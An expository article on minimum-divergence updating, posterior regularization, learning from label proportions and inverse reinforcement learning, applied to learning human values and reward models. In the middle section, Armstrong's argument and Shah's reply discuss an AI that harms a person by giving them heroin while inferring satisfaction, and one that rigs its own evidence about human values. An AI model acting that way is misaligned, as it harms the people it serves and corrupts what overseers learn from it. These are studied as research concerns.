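The same arithmetic applies when the outcomes are hypotheses about what people value. When the delivery robot has to lower its average value for a minute of a customer's time from 70 cents to 50 cents, the minimum-divergence update assigns probabilities of about 46%, 35% and 18% to the values 10 cents, 50 cents and $1.50.

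In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that advanced AI systems should use minimum-divergence updating for morality. A system would spread its credence over many value systems, rather than receive one final account of what is good from its developers, and it would protect the conditions under which people can keep debating and revising their values. When new moral evidence arrived, the system would move to the credences that fit the evidence and diverge least from its current ones. Millidge's reason is that nobody should claim more certainty about morality than the evidence supports. For him, that evidence includes people's stated preferences, expressions of suffering, thought experiments and scientific studies of consciousness.

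He distinguishes two formats for this evidence. A data point makes some moral hypotheses more likely relative to others, as in ordinary Bayesian inference, while a constraint fixes a property of the whole distribution, such as an average. He adds that a data point is technically a constraint too, since observing something fixes its probability at one.

Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, give the mathematics behind that remark. They start from a joint distribution over hypotheses and possible observations. Seeing a particular observation imposes the constraint that this observation has probability one. The smallest change that satisfies it deletes every combination with a different observation and rescales the rest. What remains is the old probability of each hypothesis given the observation, which is Bayes' rule. Caticha and Giffin credit the first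 derivation of this result to Peter Williams. When someone also constrains the average of a quantity f, the formula gains one factor:

new credence ∝ old credence × likelihood of the data × exp(λf)

One rule can handle both formats, but it doesn't determine which format a particular report belongs to. Suppose a system considers three hypotheses about how often people would want a model to refuse borderline requests: 5%, 10% and 30% of the time. Its credences in them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its average is 11.5%. Then it receives a report containing the figure 15%.

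If the report means that the average over hypotheses should be 15%, the system shifts credence towards the hypotheses with higher rates. But the 15% could instead come from an audit in which reviewers looked at 100 borderline requests and approved of refusing 15. If q is the chance, under a given hypothesis, that reviewers approve of refusing any one request, the likelihood of that result is proportional to q¹⁵(1 − q)⁸⁵. The result is then about 330 times as likely under the 10% hypothesis as under the 5% hypothesis, and about 130 times as likely as under the 30% hypothesis.

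| Approved refusal rate | Starting credence | Credence if the mean must be 15% | Credence if 15 of 100 audited refusals were approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.005 |

Treating the figure as a constraint raises the system's credence in the 30% hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.35, so the system remains uncertain. Treating the same figure as an audit result instead cuts that credence to 0.005 and makes the system almost sure.

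The system may be sure of a false hypothesis. None of the three has a rate of 15%, and a fourth that did would make the audit result about 3.4 times as likely as the 10% hypothesis does. Neither update can give that hypothesis any credence, because both only redistribute credence among hypotheses that already have some. Millidge similarly argues that no evidence could change the beliefs of a system that starts out completely certain of one morality. He also warns that many near-identical theories could dominate a decision by their number alone, so the starting distribution needs as much care as the updates.

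Order matters when a system receives both kinds of report. If it first constrains the mean to 15% and then conditions on the audit, its credence in the 10% hypothesis ends at about 0.99 and the mean falls to 10.2%. If it requires the final credences to satisfy both the constraint and the audit, they are about 0.75 for the 10% hypothesis and 0.25 for the 30% hypothesis.

Giffin and Caticha use the example of a factory that makes loaded dice to show when each procedure is right. On average, the factory's dice land on 2 twice as often as on 5. A customer who buys one die and rolls it many times should use the factory average as a starting point and let the rolls override it, because the average may not fit that die. An engineer who rolls dice sampled from the whole factory should keep the average as a constraint on the final answer, since the rolls and the average both describe the factory.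 In the refusal case, the right procedure depends on whether the 15% average and the audit describe the same people, and whether the average still holds after the audit.

Stuart Armstrong makes a broader version of this point in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*. Researchers often suggest that an AI should start with a prior over human preferences and update it, but Armstrong argues that the prior is of little use on its own and that almost all of the problem is in the update rule. Behaviour implies nothing about preferences without what he calls a bridging law, an assumption that connects the two. One common bridging law is that people know their own reward function and act on it with some random error. An AI that relied on this law could give someone heroin, watch them ask for more, and conclude that it had found an efficient way to satisfy them. A more accurate law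 would be that people have an imperfect idea of their own values and act with biases, but it is useless until someone specifies the imperfections and biases.

In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah replied that a well-designed system would have no reason to rig its own evidence. If one system both learns about a fixed reward and acts on it, the laws of probability require its average belief after the evidence to equal its belief before, so it can't expect to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses. Shah agreed that rigging is a danger if a fixed rule updates the beliefs while a separate, better-informed system chooses the actions. He also accepted that a system with a false bridging law could still learn the wrong values without rigging its evidence.

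Shah answers the worry about deliberate rigging, but not most of Armstrong's argument. Minimum divergence doesn't supply the missing bridging law, so someone must still decide whether "15%" is an average over hypotheses, a count of approved cases or a careless guess. Minimum-divergence updating can also break the property Shah relies on, as an old puzzle shows.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published the puzzle in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin is lost during a war game. She could be in friendly Blue territory or enemy Red territory, and each has a headquarters area and a second company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Before her radio goes dead, her headquarters tells her that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Red headquarters area.

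The message seems to contain no information about whether she is in Red or Blue territory. Van Fraassen put the problem to many seminar and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly answered that the probability of Blue should stay at 0.50. The minimum-divergence rule raises it to 0.533.

Blue becomes more likely because this reduces the total divergence. Moving from even odds to 3 to 1 inside Red territory adds 0.131 nats for each unit of probability on Red. With Red at 0.50, the total is 0.0654 nats. Making Red slightly less likely reduces that amount, although moving probability to Blue adds a little divergence. The total is lowest, at 0.0633 nats, when Blue has a probability of 0.533. The probability of Blue would rise for any uneven odds, whichever Red area they favoured. Judy could therefore predict the direction of her update before she heard the odds, and van Fraassen joked that she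 might be indulging in wishful thinking.

The popular answer also faces an objection, which van Fraassen credits to Williams. Suppose headquarters had said that if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the headquarters area. That seems to mean that she is not in Red's second company area. Conditioning on this leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. The minimum-divergence rule also gives 2/3 here, and its answer rises smoothly from 1/2 to 2/3 as the odds become more extreme. Anyone who keeps 1/2 for every other message has to accept a sudden jump at certainty. Van Fraassen considered this a decisive flaw in the popular answer, and in later work he endorsed minimum divergence along with a family of similar rules.

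Predictable updates also occur with ordinary averages. In the example with three hypotheses about refusals, suppose the system expects a report that the mean should be either 8% or 15%, with equal probability. These average to 11.5%, its current mean, so it has no reason to expect the mean to rise or fall. Yet its credence in the 10% hypothesis falls from 0.30 to 0.29 if the report says 8%, and to 0.27 if it says 15%. This fall is predictable before the report arrives. Bayesian updating rules that out, because a Bayesian's current credence must equal the average of the credences it expects to have after the report.

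Friedman and Shimony raised this kind of objection in 1971. Grünwald and Halpern report in *Updating Probabilities* that Teddy Seidenfeld later strengthened Friedman and Shimony's results. He showed that ordinary conditioning cannot reproduce the minimum-divergence answer in any larger model of Judy's situation that includes the possible messages.

Grove and Halpern keep the popular answer by treating the message as a true report of what headquarters believes, whereas van Fraassen treats it as an order to Judy to make her beliefs fit it. In their model, Judy starts with a uniform distribution over the beliefs that headquarters might hold, and she expects it to announce its odds within Red territory whatever they are. She conditions on the announcement and then averages the beliefs that headquarters might still hold. Her probability of Blue stays at 1/2 for every message. The model also avoids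 the jump at certainty, because it treats "certainly" as a rounded figure that leaves a tiny chance of the other area.

They acknowledge that their result depends on those assumptions. If headquarters would mention Red territory only when it thought the platoon was probably there, the same words should make Blue less likely. The story leaves out what else headquarters might have said, so it doesn't determine an answer.

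### Modelling how a message came about

Conditioning can go wrong for the same reason, and the best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Conditioning only on the fact that the car isn't behind door 3 gives doors 1 and 2 equal chances. But the host always opens an unpicked door that hides a goat, so he has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, while he can open either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If he chooses at random in that second case, door 2 has a 2/3 chance of hiding the car.

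Grünwald and Halpern therefore recommend working in a larger space that includes what the speaker would have said in each situation. They prove that minimum-divergence updating rarely agrees with conditioning in that space. In their simplest case, a report gives the rates of two overlapping groups, such as refusals and outputs in Spanish, and the speaker could have sent either of two such reports. The rule can agree with conditioning for both reports only if, within each report, the smallest change that meets one of the two rates also meets the other. Almost no pairs of rates satisfy this condition. They add that in many situations, ignoring the extra information gives better results than any of the standard update rules.

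They do identify one important case in which minimum divergence works well: when the constraint is an observed average over many independent draws from the base distribution. Suppose a thousand people each independently hold one of the three views about refusals, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we learn from a poll only that their approved rates average 15%. Conditioning on that average implies that about 38% of them approve a rate of 5%, 27% a rate of 10% and 35% a rate of 30%. These numbers match the earlier result, but here they describe how views are spread across people. The audit reading assumes instead that a single hypothesis is correct and that every approved refusal is evidence about which one it is.

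If the starting probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of an average as high as 15% among a thousand people would be less than one in a trillion trillion. Anyone who saw such a poll should conclude that the starting probabilities were wrong, and the right update would then depend on how uncertain they had been about those probabilities. With twenty people, an average of 15% would be only mildly surprising, but the tilt would match exact conditioning less closely.

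The objections are much weaker when a constraint is an instruction about outputs. A developer who asks for a 10% refusal rate wants the model to change, not to infer something from a reported fact, and keeping the change small is a sensible default whatever the developer might have said instead. The default is harder to defend when the system receives a rate as evidence and must update its beliefs. It should first model who measured the rate and under what conditions they would have reported it, especially since people may choose their reports to steer the system.

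Instructions can still have the side effect that Judy's message had. Suppose half of a model's biographies are of scientists, and 20% of those scientists are women. A developer requires that share to be 40%. The minimum-divergence solution meets the target but also reduces scientists' share of all biographies from 50% to 47%. To prevent this, the developer can add a second constraint that keeps scientists at 50%.

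## Posterior regularization and learning from group totals

Minimum-divergence updating can shift a classifier's guesses about a batch of comments until they average the 12% that a moderator's audit found, but it changes only those guesses. The moderator also needs a classifier that works on next week's comments, so the 12% rate has to change the rule the classifier applies to each comment.

### Posterior regularization

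Posterior regularization alternates between correcting a model's guesses and refitting the model to the corrected guesses. *Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints* (Graça, Ganchev and Taskar, 2007) introduced the method, and *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) gave a fuller account. Their running example is a program that tags each word of a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The program has few or no correctly tagged sentences to learn from, but its engineers know that every sentence should contain at least one verb.

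The engineers begin by defining a constraint set. It contains every probability distribution over the missing tags that keeps the expected value of a chosen feature within a bound. Here the feature is the number of verbs in a sentence, and its expected value must be at least 1. Training then repeats two steps:

1. Projection: find the distribution q in the constraint set with the smallest KL divergence from the model's current predictions p. This is the exponential tilt again.
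2. Refitting: adjust the model so that it gives the highest possible probability to labels sampled from q, as if people had supplied those labels.

Together, the two steps maximise

log-likelihood of the data − KL(q from p)

The log-likelihood measures how probable the model makes the text and any labels the engineers have. The "posterior" in the method's name is p, the model's distribution over the missing labels given the text. Neither step can lower the total, but training may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

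The constraint applies only to the expected value. If each word in a two-word sentence has a 50% chance of being a verb, the expected number of verbs is 1 and the constraint is met. But if the two tags are independent, the sentence has a 25% chance of containing no verb.

### A worked example

Two forums have three comments each. Two of the comments in forum A contain the word "idiot", as does one in forum B. An auditor reports that two of forum A's comments and one of forum B's are abusive, without saying which. The classifier has only two settings, the probability that a comment with "idiot" is abusive and the probability that a comment without it is. Both start at 50%.

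The guesses must average 67% in forum A and 33% in forum B, so the projection doubles the odds of abuse for each of forum A's three comments and halves them for each of forum B's. Refitting then pools the comments from both forums. Of the three comments with "idiot", two now have a guess of 67% and one has a guess of 33%, so the classifier's setting for such comments becomes the average of those guesses, 56%. Its setting for the other comments becomes 44%.

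| Comments | Start | Projection, round 1 | Refitted model, round 1 | Projection, round 2 | Refitted model, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A, with "idiot" (two) | 50% | 67% | 56% | 70% | 60% |
| Forum A, without (one) | 50% | 67% | 44% | 60% | 40% |
| Forum B, with "idiot" (one) | 50% | 33% | 56% | 40% | 60% |
| Forum B, without (two) | 50% | 33% | 44% | 30% | 40% |

After ten rounds the settings are about 80% and 20%. They keep moving towards 100% and 0%, the only pair that matches both totals. The classifier never received a label for any single comment. It learned only from the fact that the forum with more "idiot" comments also had more abuse.

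After two rounds, the classifier gives a comment without "idiot" a 40% chance of being abusive, but the projected guess for such a comment in forum A is 60%. The projected guess uses forum A's known total, so the moderator can apply it to the audited batch but not to new comments.

Some constraints apply to new data as well. Ganchev and colleagues worked on programs that match each word of an English sentence to its French translation. Standard training tended to match a rare word to four or five words at once, so they added the constraint that each word should have at most one expected match. Building this constraint into the model itself would have made the model intractable. With the constraint, the uncertainty in the program's translation probabilities fell from 2.0–2.6 bits to 0.6 bits, or roughly from five equally likely translations per word to one and a half. Since any new sentence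 should obey the same constraint, they could also project the predictions at test time, and they found that this always improved the results.

### Penalties and noisy observations

Generalized expectation criteria, which Mann and McCallum (2010) survey in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, do without the separate distribution q. The engineer adds a penalty to the training objective for the distance between the model's own average prediction and the target:

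log-likelihood of the data − σ × distance(average prediction, target)

The number σ controls the size of the penalty for a miss. This method is simpler to state than posterior regularization but can be much slower, because each training step requires computing the covariance between the constraint's feature and every feature in the model. For models that label sequences of words, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of possible labels, compared with the square for posterior regularization.

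In *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families* (2009), Liang, Jordan and Klein treat a constraint as a measurement, so the figure a person gives is a noisy reading of the true labels' total. For example, the noise model might allow any reading within two percentage points of the truth. Training then favours models under which the reading was likely.

The difference matters most in small groups. Suppose someone reports that exactly one of two comments is abusive, and the model gives each a 50% chance. The expected number is already 1, so neither posterior regularization nor a generalized expectation penalty changes anything. The measurement approach uses the probability of the report itself. If the report has no noise, that probability is only 50%, because both comments or neither could be abusive. With guesses of 90% and 10%, it rises to 82%. The measurement approach therefore favours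 confident guesses, and other data must determine which comment gets the 90%. In a batch of 5,000 comments, the actual share will usually be within a percentage point of the average prediction, so the difference matters much less.

Exact calculation with measurements is usually intractable because it requires summing over every possible labelling of the data. Ganchev and colleagues show that the approximation Liang and colleagues used in their experiments gives the posterior regularization objective.

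In *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*, Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2009) tested their algorithm, which has the same objective as posterior regularization, against generalized expectation. They used five text classification datasets, with two sets of constraints for each. Their algorithm did significantly better in three of the ten comparisons, and generalized expectation did significantly better in two.

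They also trained models to divide apartment advertisements into eleven kinds of field, such as rent and size, without any labelled advertisements. Generalized expectation labelled 66.6% of words correctly and the projection method 61.2%. The projection method reached 68.1% once they added a constraint that 90% of neighbouring words should belong to the same field. They didn't add it to generalized expectation, whose computing time would then have grown with the fourth power of the number of labels. The result is evidence that faster computation lets engineers use more constraints, but it doesn't show that projection learns more from the same constraints.

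A third experiment combined constraints with ordinary labels to split citations of research papers into fields such as author, title and date. Bellare and colleagues used eleven constraints, such as "quotation marks appear only in titles". The table also includes constraint-driven learning, an earlier method that keeps only a short list of the most likely labellings instead of a full distribution.

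| Labelled citations | Labels alone | Labels and constraints | Constraint-driven learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 79.8% | 85.1% | 79.4% |
| 300 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 88.2% |

The constraints added 12 points with five labelled citations but less than one point with 300. Even with only five, labelling another fifteen helped more than writing the eleven constraints. Much of the lead over constraint-driven learning probably came from a better underlying model, because with 300 labelled citations Bellare and colleagues' model beat that method by almost six points before they added any constraints.

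### What a minute of human effort buys

Those results don't include the time spent writing the constraints. In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (2008), Druck, Mann and McCallum timed three people as they taught a program to sort messages into two topics. In one task, the topics were baseball and hockey. Each person looked at 100 words, one at a time, and assigned each word to a topic or skipped it, then did the same with 100 whole messages.

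The program turned each labelled word into an aggregate constraint. If someone assigned "puck" to hockey, the constraint was that 90% of messages containing "puck" should be about hockey. The program could also learn about other words. If "goal" often appears alongside "puck", raising the weight on "goal" helps to meet the constraint. A penalty on the squares of the weights favors spreading weight across both words, because two weights of 1 add less to the penalty than a single weight of 2. On a task with twenty topics, using these extra words raised the program's score from 0.64 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

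On average, labelling a word was 3.7 times as fast as labelling a message, and labelling words gave a final accuracy one percentage point higher. When the task was to separate messages about IBM computers from messages about Macs, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling messages gave 77%. On baseball and hockey, one participant reached 90% after 90 seconds of labelling words, while accuracy was still around 50%, no better than guessing, after the same time spent labelling messages.

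The design slightly favoured labelling messages, because the participants did this second, when they already knew the task. But there were only three participants, and every task involved topics that a single word can identify. Simulated annotators did worse on movie reviews, where the program had to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. An automatic method proposed 50 words for each trial, and the simulated annotator found an average of only 4.6 of them informative. The resulting classifier scored 0.62, which a conventional classifier could match with 20 labelled reviews. When the researchers used the true labels to pick the 50 most informative words, the score was 0.80, and a conventional classifier needed 150 labelled reviews to match it. Many judgements that developers want from people, such as whether an answer is condescending, are probably more like judging whether a review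 is favourable than like recognising that a message is about hockey.

The participants also named only the topic, not a proportion. Druck and colleagues chose the 90% figure themselves because they doubted that people could estimate such rates accurately. The classifiers still worked well, which suggests that a rough figure is often enough for learning which words matter. It may not be enough when the rate itself is the goal, as with a limit on harmful answers.

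### Learning from label proportions

Sometimes group totals are the only labels available. To protect privacy, Apple's advertising system reports purchases to advertisers for groups of users, but advertisers still want to predict which individual clicks lead to a purchase. Researchers call this problem learning from label proportions. In its simplest version, the groups are random and the model learns from the share of positive labels in each group.

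Suppose each group contains k comments, a share a of the group is abusive, and the overall share is p. Take one comment with a hidden label y, which is 1 if it is abusive and 0 if not. The group contains ka abusive comments. On average, the other k − 1 comments account for (k − 1)p of them. Subtracting that amount gives an estimate of y:

corrected label = ka − (k − 1)p = k(a − p) + p

Suppose each group has ten comments and 30% of all comments are abusive. If a group contains four abusive comments, each of its members gets a corrected label of 10 × (0.4 − 0.3) + 0.3 = 1.3. If it contains two, each gets −0.7. Neither number is a valid probability, but the corrected labels average out to the true labels. An abusive comment belongs to a group with 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 abusive comments on average, which gives an average corrected label of 1. A harmless comment belongs to a group with 2.7 on average,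 which gives 0.

Without the correction, an engineer might label each member of a group with the group's share. A classifier trained this way would learn to score clearly abusive comments 0.37 and clearly harmless ones 0.27. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) applies the correction to the training loss, so the correction works with almost any kind of model.

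The price is noise. The corrected label can also be written as

y + the sum of (label − p) over the other k − 1 comments

An ordinary label has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.3. Each of the other nine comments adds 0.21, because the comments are independent. The corrected label's variance is therefore kp(1 − p) = 2.1, ten times as large. Averaging within the group doesn't help, because all ten comments share the same corrected label.

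### How much data group totals require

With groups of size k, the 2023 method was guaranteed to match ordinary labels given about k² times as many examples, or about a hundred times as many for groups of ten. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, reduced the factor to about k for models that minimise squared error. They also proved that no method can do better in general, even when the true rule is one the model can represent.

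The improvement comes from measuring labels and predictions relative to their averages. For each group, the method measures how far the number of positive labels exceeds the expected number and checks whether the model's predictions are also higher than usual. A good model predicts more positives in the groups that have more. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to other training losses, including the log loss that most classifiers use, and to problems with more than two classes. The variance of its estimate for each group doesn't grow with the group's size.

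Learning from totals takes about k times as many examples, but each group contains k of them, so the number of groups needed is about the same as the number of individual labels. If a classifier needs 1,000 labelled comments, it needs roughly 1,000 totals from groups of ten, which cover 10,000 comments. A total for a random group is therefore about as useful for training as one individual label, however large the group is. If a reviewer has to read ten comments to count the abusive ones, reporting only the count wastes about nine tenths of the effort. Totals make sense when they come from another source, such as sales records or election results, or when individual labels must stay private.

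Well-chosen groups can do much better. In *Learning from Aggregated Data*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023) compared random groups with groups of examples that share a feature. They proved that grouping by features loses nothing for additive models, which add up separate scores for different features or small sets of features. For example, training adjusts the weight on the word "idiot" using the sum of the differences between prediction and label over every comment that contains it. The labels affect this sum only through their total, so the only label information training needs for this weight is the number of abusive comments that contain the word. Each of the other features needs its own grouping, so every comment belongs to several groups.

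Chen and colleagues tested this on 41 million records of online advertisements. They grouped the records by pairs of features and trained additive models built from small neural networks. Models trained on totals had the same test error as models trained on individual labels, while models trained on totals for random groups always had higher error. However, the guarantee doesn't cover patterns that depend on combinations of features that weren't grouped together. Suppose a comment is abusive when it contains either "idiot" or "genius" but not both, as might happen with sarcasm. If each word appears in half of all comments, independently of the other, then for each word, half of the comments that contain it are abusive, and so are half of those that don't. A model could learn this pattern from totals for each combination of the two words, but not from totals for each word separately.

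The labelled words in Druck and colleagues' experiment also define groups by a shared feature, which helps explain why so little effort achieved so much. Someone who says that "puck" indicates hockey gives an approximate total for all the messages that contain the word, without reading any of them.

### When totals identify the rule

In the forum example, two totals were enough to determine two settings. Let x be the probability of abuse for a comment with "idiot" and z the probability for one without it. The audit gives two equations:

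2x + z = 2 (forum A)

x + 2z = 1 (forum B)

The only solution is x = 1 and z = 0. With forum A alone, another solution would be x = 0.5 and z = 1, which treats "idiot" as a sign of politeness. Setting both to 0.67 would also work, but this solution is degenerate because the classifier matches the total while giving every comment the same score. Posterior regularization would reach it after one round from the 50% starting point and stop there. Adding more forums wouldn't help if they all had the same mix of comments, because each would give the same equation.

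As Ganchev and colleagues note, if a classifier has no labelled data and no prior preference among its settings, every model that meets the constraints scores equally well on the objective. The choice among them must then depend on something else, such as the starting point, a penalty on large weights or a few ordinary labels.

Even a unique solution can be wrong, because the two equations rest on the assumption that "idiot" means the same thing in both forums. Suppose instead that two thirds of comments in forum A and one third in forum B are abusive, whatever words they contain. The audit would produce the same totals, and the classifier would still learn to treat "idiot" as always signaling abuse. The totals could not reveal this mistake, but labels on a handful of individual comments probably would.

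Random grouping removes this danger because the groups differ only by chance, but the classifier then has only those chance differences to learn from. Suppose one rule flags every comment with "idiot", another flags every comment with "clown", and each word appears in 30% of comments. The overall share of abusive comments can't show which rule is right, because both predict 30%. But some groups will happen to contain more comments with "idiot" than others, and if those groups also have more abuse, the "idiot" rule is probably correct. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that this is the hard case, in which the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the size of the groups. If the two rules predict clearly different overall shares, the overall share is enough to tell them apart, and larger groups don't require more examples.

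The most obvious training method, called proportion matching, simply makes the average prediction in each group as close as possible to the group's share. It can fail badly. For random groups, the expected squared gap, multiplied by k, equals

variance of the single-case errors + k × (average error)²

The error on single cases is the same sum without the k. Large groups therefore exaggerate the importance of getting the overall total right. Suppose 30% of comments are abusive and an engineer must choose between two classifiers. One catches every abusive comment but wrongly flags harmless comments amounting to 10% of all comments. The other gives every comment a score of 0.3.

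| Classifier | Squared error on single comments | Proportion-matching loss, k = 10 | Proportion-matching loss, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all abuse, with some false alarms | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| Scores every comment 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Proportion matching selects the useful classifier with groups of ten, but with groups of more than twelve it selects the one that gives every comment the same output.

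The failure depends on the lack of a better classifier, since a perfect one would have had zero loss for any group size. *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) suggests that this is why proportion matching often works in practice despite its poor guarantees, since large neural networks are flexible enough to come close to the true rule. Proportion matching may work less well for people's judgements of AI outputs, because reviewers often disagree about the same answer. This disagreement is a risk only when the model is too simple to represent the share of reviewers who approve of each answer.

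### Reward models

All of these experiments involved ordinary prediction tasks such as sorting messages, tagging words, classifying images and predicting responses to advertisements. None involved training a reward model, so their figures for time saved and data needed may not apply to RLHF.

Applebaum and colleagues' method should carry over to pairwise comparisons in one case, where a company sorts them into random groups and releases only the totals, perhaps to protect its reviewers' privacy. Each comparison has a yes-or-no label for whether the first answer won, and the method covers the log loss that reward models usually train with. With the answers in random order, p would be 0.5, and groups of ten would raise the variance of a corrected label from 0.25 to 2.5.

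People are more likely to report something like "the new model won 70% of its comparisons with the old one", which is a single total for one large group. A reward model could match this total by scoring every answer from the new model ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the old model's answer. It would then predict a 70% chance of winning for every pair, without having learned anything about what makes one of the new model's answers better than another.

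## Inferring reward functions from averages

In the methods so far, someone states a target and the update finds a weight that meets it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with averages from people's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

### Matching a demonstrator's averages

A good driver balances speed, lane choice and distance from other cars, but can rarely say how much each matters. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right lane or hitting another car. The expected reward for a trip is then the sum of the features' expected totals over the trip, each multiplied by its weight. Abbeel and Ng call these totals, which count later moments slightly less, feature expectations.

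If a learner's totals equal the driver's, the learner earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are. It can therefore do as well as the driver without knowing what the driver values. The learner finds such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any way of driving and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
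3. Train a new policy to maximise reward under those weights, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until the margin is close to zero. Some mixture of the listed policies then comes close to the demonstrator's totals.

To test this, one of the two researchers drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous.

| Style | Collision rate, demonstrator | Collision rate, learner | Weight on collisions |
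|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off-road, returning to the right lane to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two demonstrations have the same collision rate, but one driver wanted to hit cars and the other didn't care, so a collision rate alone is weak evidence of what a driver wants. The other averages distinguish the two drivers. The first spent 71% of the time off the road and came back to hit cars, while the second never left the middle lane.

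Abbeel and Ng don't guarantee that the learned weights are right, and the learner sometimes matched the demonstrator only loosely. The "nasty" demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learner spent 32%. But copying behaviour doesn't require the right weights. A robotics textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still presents feature matching as a way around the ambiguity of rewards.

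### Many rewards for the same averages

Suppose a commuter can take three routes to work and always takes the bridge. Her trips average 15 minutes and $3 in tolls. If she minimises the toll plus the value of her time, how much is a minute worth to her?

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Total cost at 70 cents a minute | Total cost at $1.90 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back road | 20 | $0 | $14.00 | $38.00 |
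| Bridge | 15 | $3 | $13.50 | $31.50 |
| Tunnel | 12 | $9 | $17.40 | $31.80 |

The bridge is cheapest at both values and at every value between 60 cents and $2. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every route equally good.

The ambiguity matters when a new road opens that takes 10 minutes and costs $8. She should stay on the bridge if she values her time at 70 cents a minute, but switch if she values it at $1.90. Someone who only wants to copy her on these three roads can ignore the ambiguity.

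Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the ambiguity by applying Jaynes's principle to routes, with the observed averages as constraints. The result is an exponential tilt of equal starting probabilities:

P(route) ∝ exp(weight on minutes × minutes + weight on dollars × dollars)

The multipliers that meet the constraints are now estimates of the person's reward weights. Suppose the commuter takes the back road on 20% of days, the bridge on 70% and the tunnel on 10%, and so averages 15.7 minutes and $3.00. The multipliers are about −0.64 per minute and −0.64 per dollar, which makes a minute worth 99 cents to her.

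The estimate of 99 cents a minute assumes that a commuter with no preferences would take each route equally often. If that commuter would instead take the back road half the time out of habit, and each of the others a quarter of the time, the same averages imply $1.13 a minute. The estimate also assumes that the variation is one person's inconsistency. The same averages could come from ten commuters who never vary: two who value a minute at 40 cents, seven at $1.50 and one at $3.

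Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and estimated what they called the drivers' collective utility function from 22 features of roads and turns. Given the start and end of a new trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival learning method. The learned weights are therefore useful for predicting routes, but the test can't show whether they match the preferences of any one of the 25 drivers.

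### Learning from trip lengths and completion times

Sometimes an observer has even less than a full set of averages. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, ask what we could learn about Alice's taste in scenery from only how long her commute takes. If she regularly takes longer than the shortest route requires, we can use a map to work out which kinds of scenery she might be avoiding or seeking.

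Their method uses this reasoning to search for likely reward functions. It picks a candidate, computes the best behaviour under it, simulates many trips and produces the same kind of summary that the observer has. Candidates whose simulated summaries resemble the real ones become more probable. The output is a distribution over reward functions, so it also shows what remains uncertain given the summaries.

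In the first test, a simulated agent crossed a grid with two or three types of unpleasant terrain to reach the centre. The program received only the agent's starting cell and the number of steps it took. Over 30 trials on small grids, the simulation method estimated the terrain penalties about as accurately as an exact calculation, and both did better than random guesses. In one plotted example, the program estimated the ratio between two penalties well but left their overall size uncertain.

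The second test used real people searching for an item in a computer menu. The program compared four numbers: the mean and spread of completion times when the item was in the menu, and the same two when it was absent. From these it estimated that each glance lasted about 260 milliseconds. Its estimates of how long users took to select an item and how often they remembered the menu's layout were less certain. Longer glances and better memory can cancel out in the completion time, so the data can't fully separate their effects.

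The fitted model predicted a mean search time of 980 milliseconds when the item was present, and the real mean was 970. But matching the average time doesn't establish how people spent it, and the model predicted 3.1 eye movements per search when people made 2.2. The program hadn't used eye movements in the fit, so they are a fair check on whether it had found the right explanation, and the result is mixed.

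The approach also requires knowing the map, how the summary relates to the trip, and that the person acts nearly optimally. Nobody has a comparable map of the answers a chatbot user might have preferred.

### Vote shares as constraints

When several annotators judge each comparison, the share who prefer one answer to the other is another kind of average. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, treat each share as a target. They fit a small set of reward functions, called an ensemble, and give each one a weight. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. An ensemble that achieves this for every pair is pairwise calibrated.

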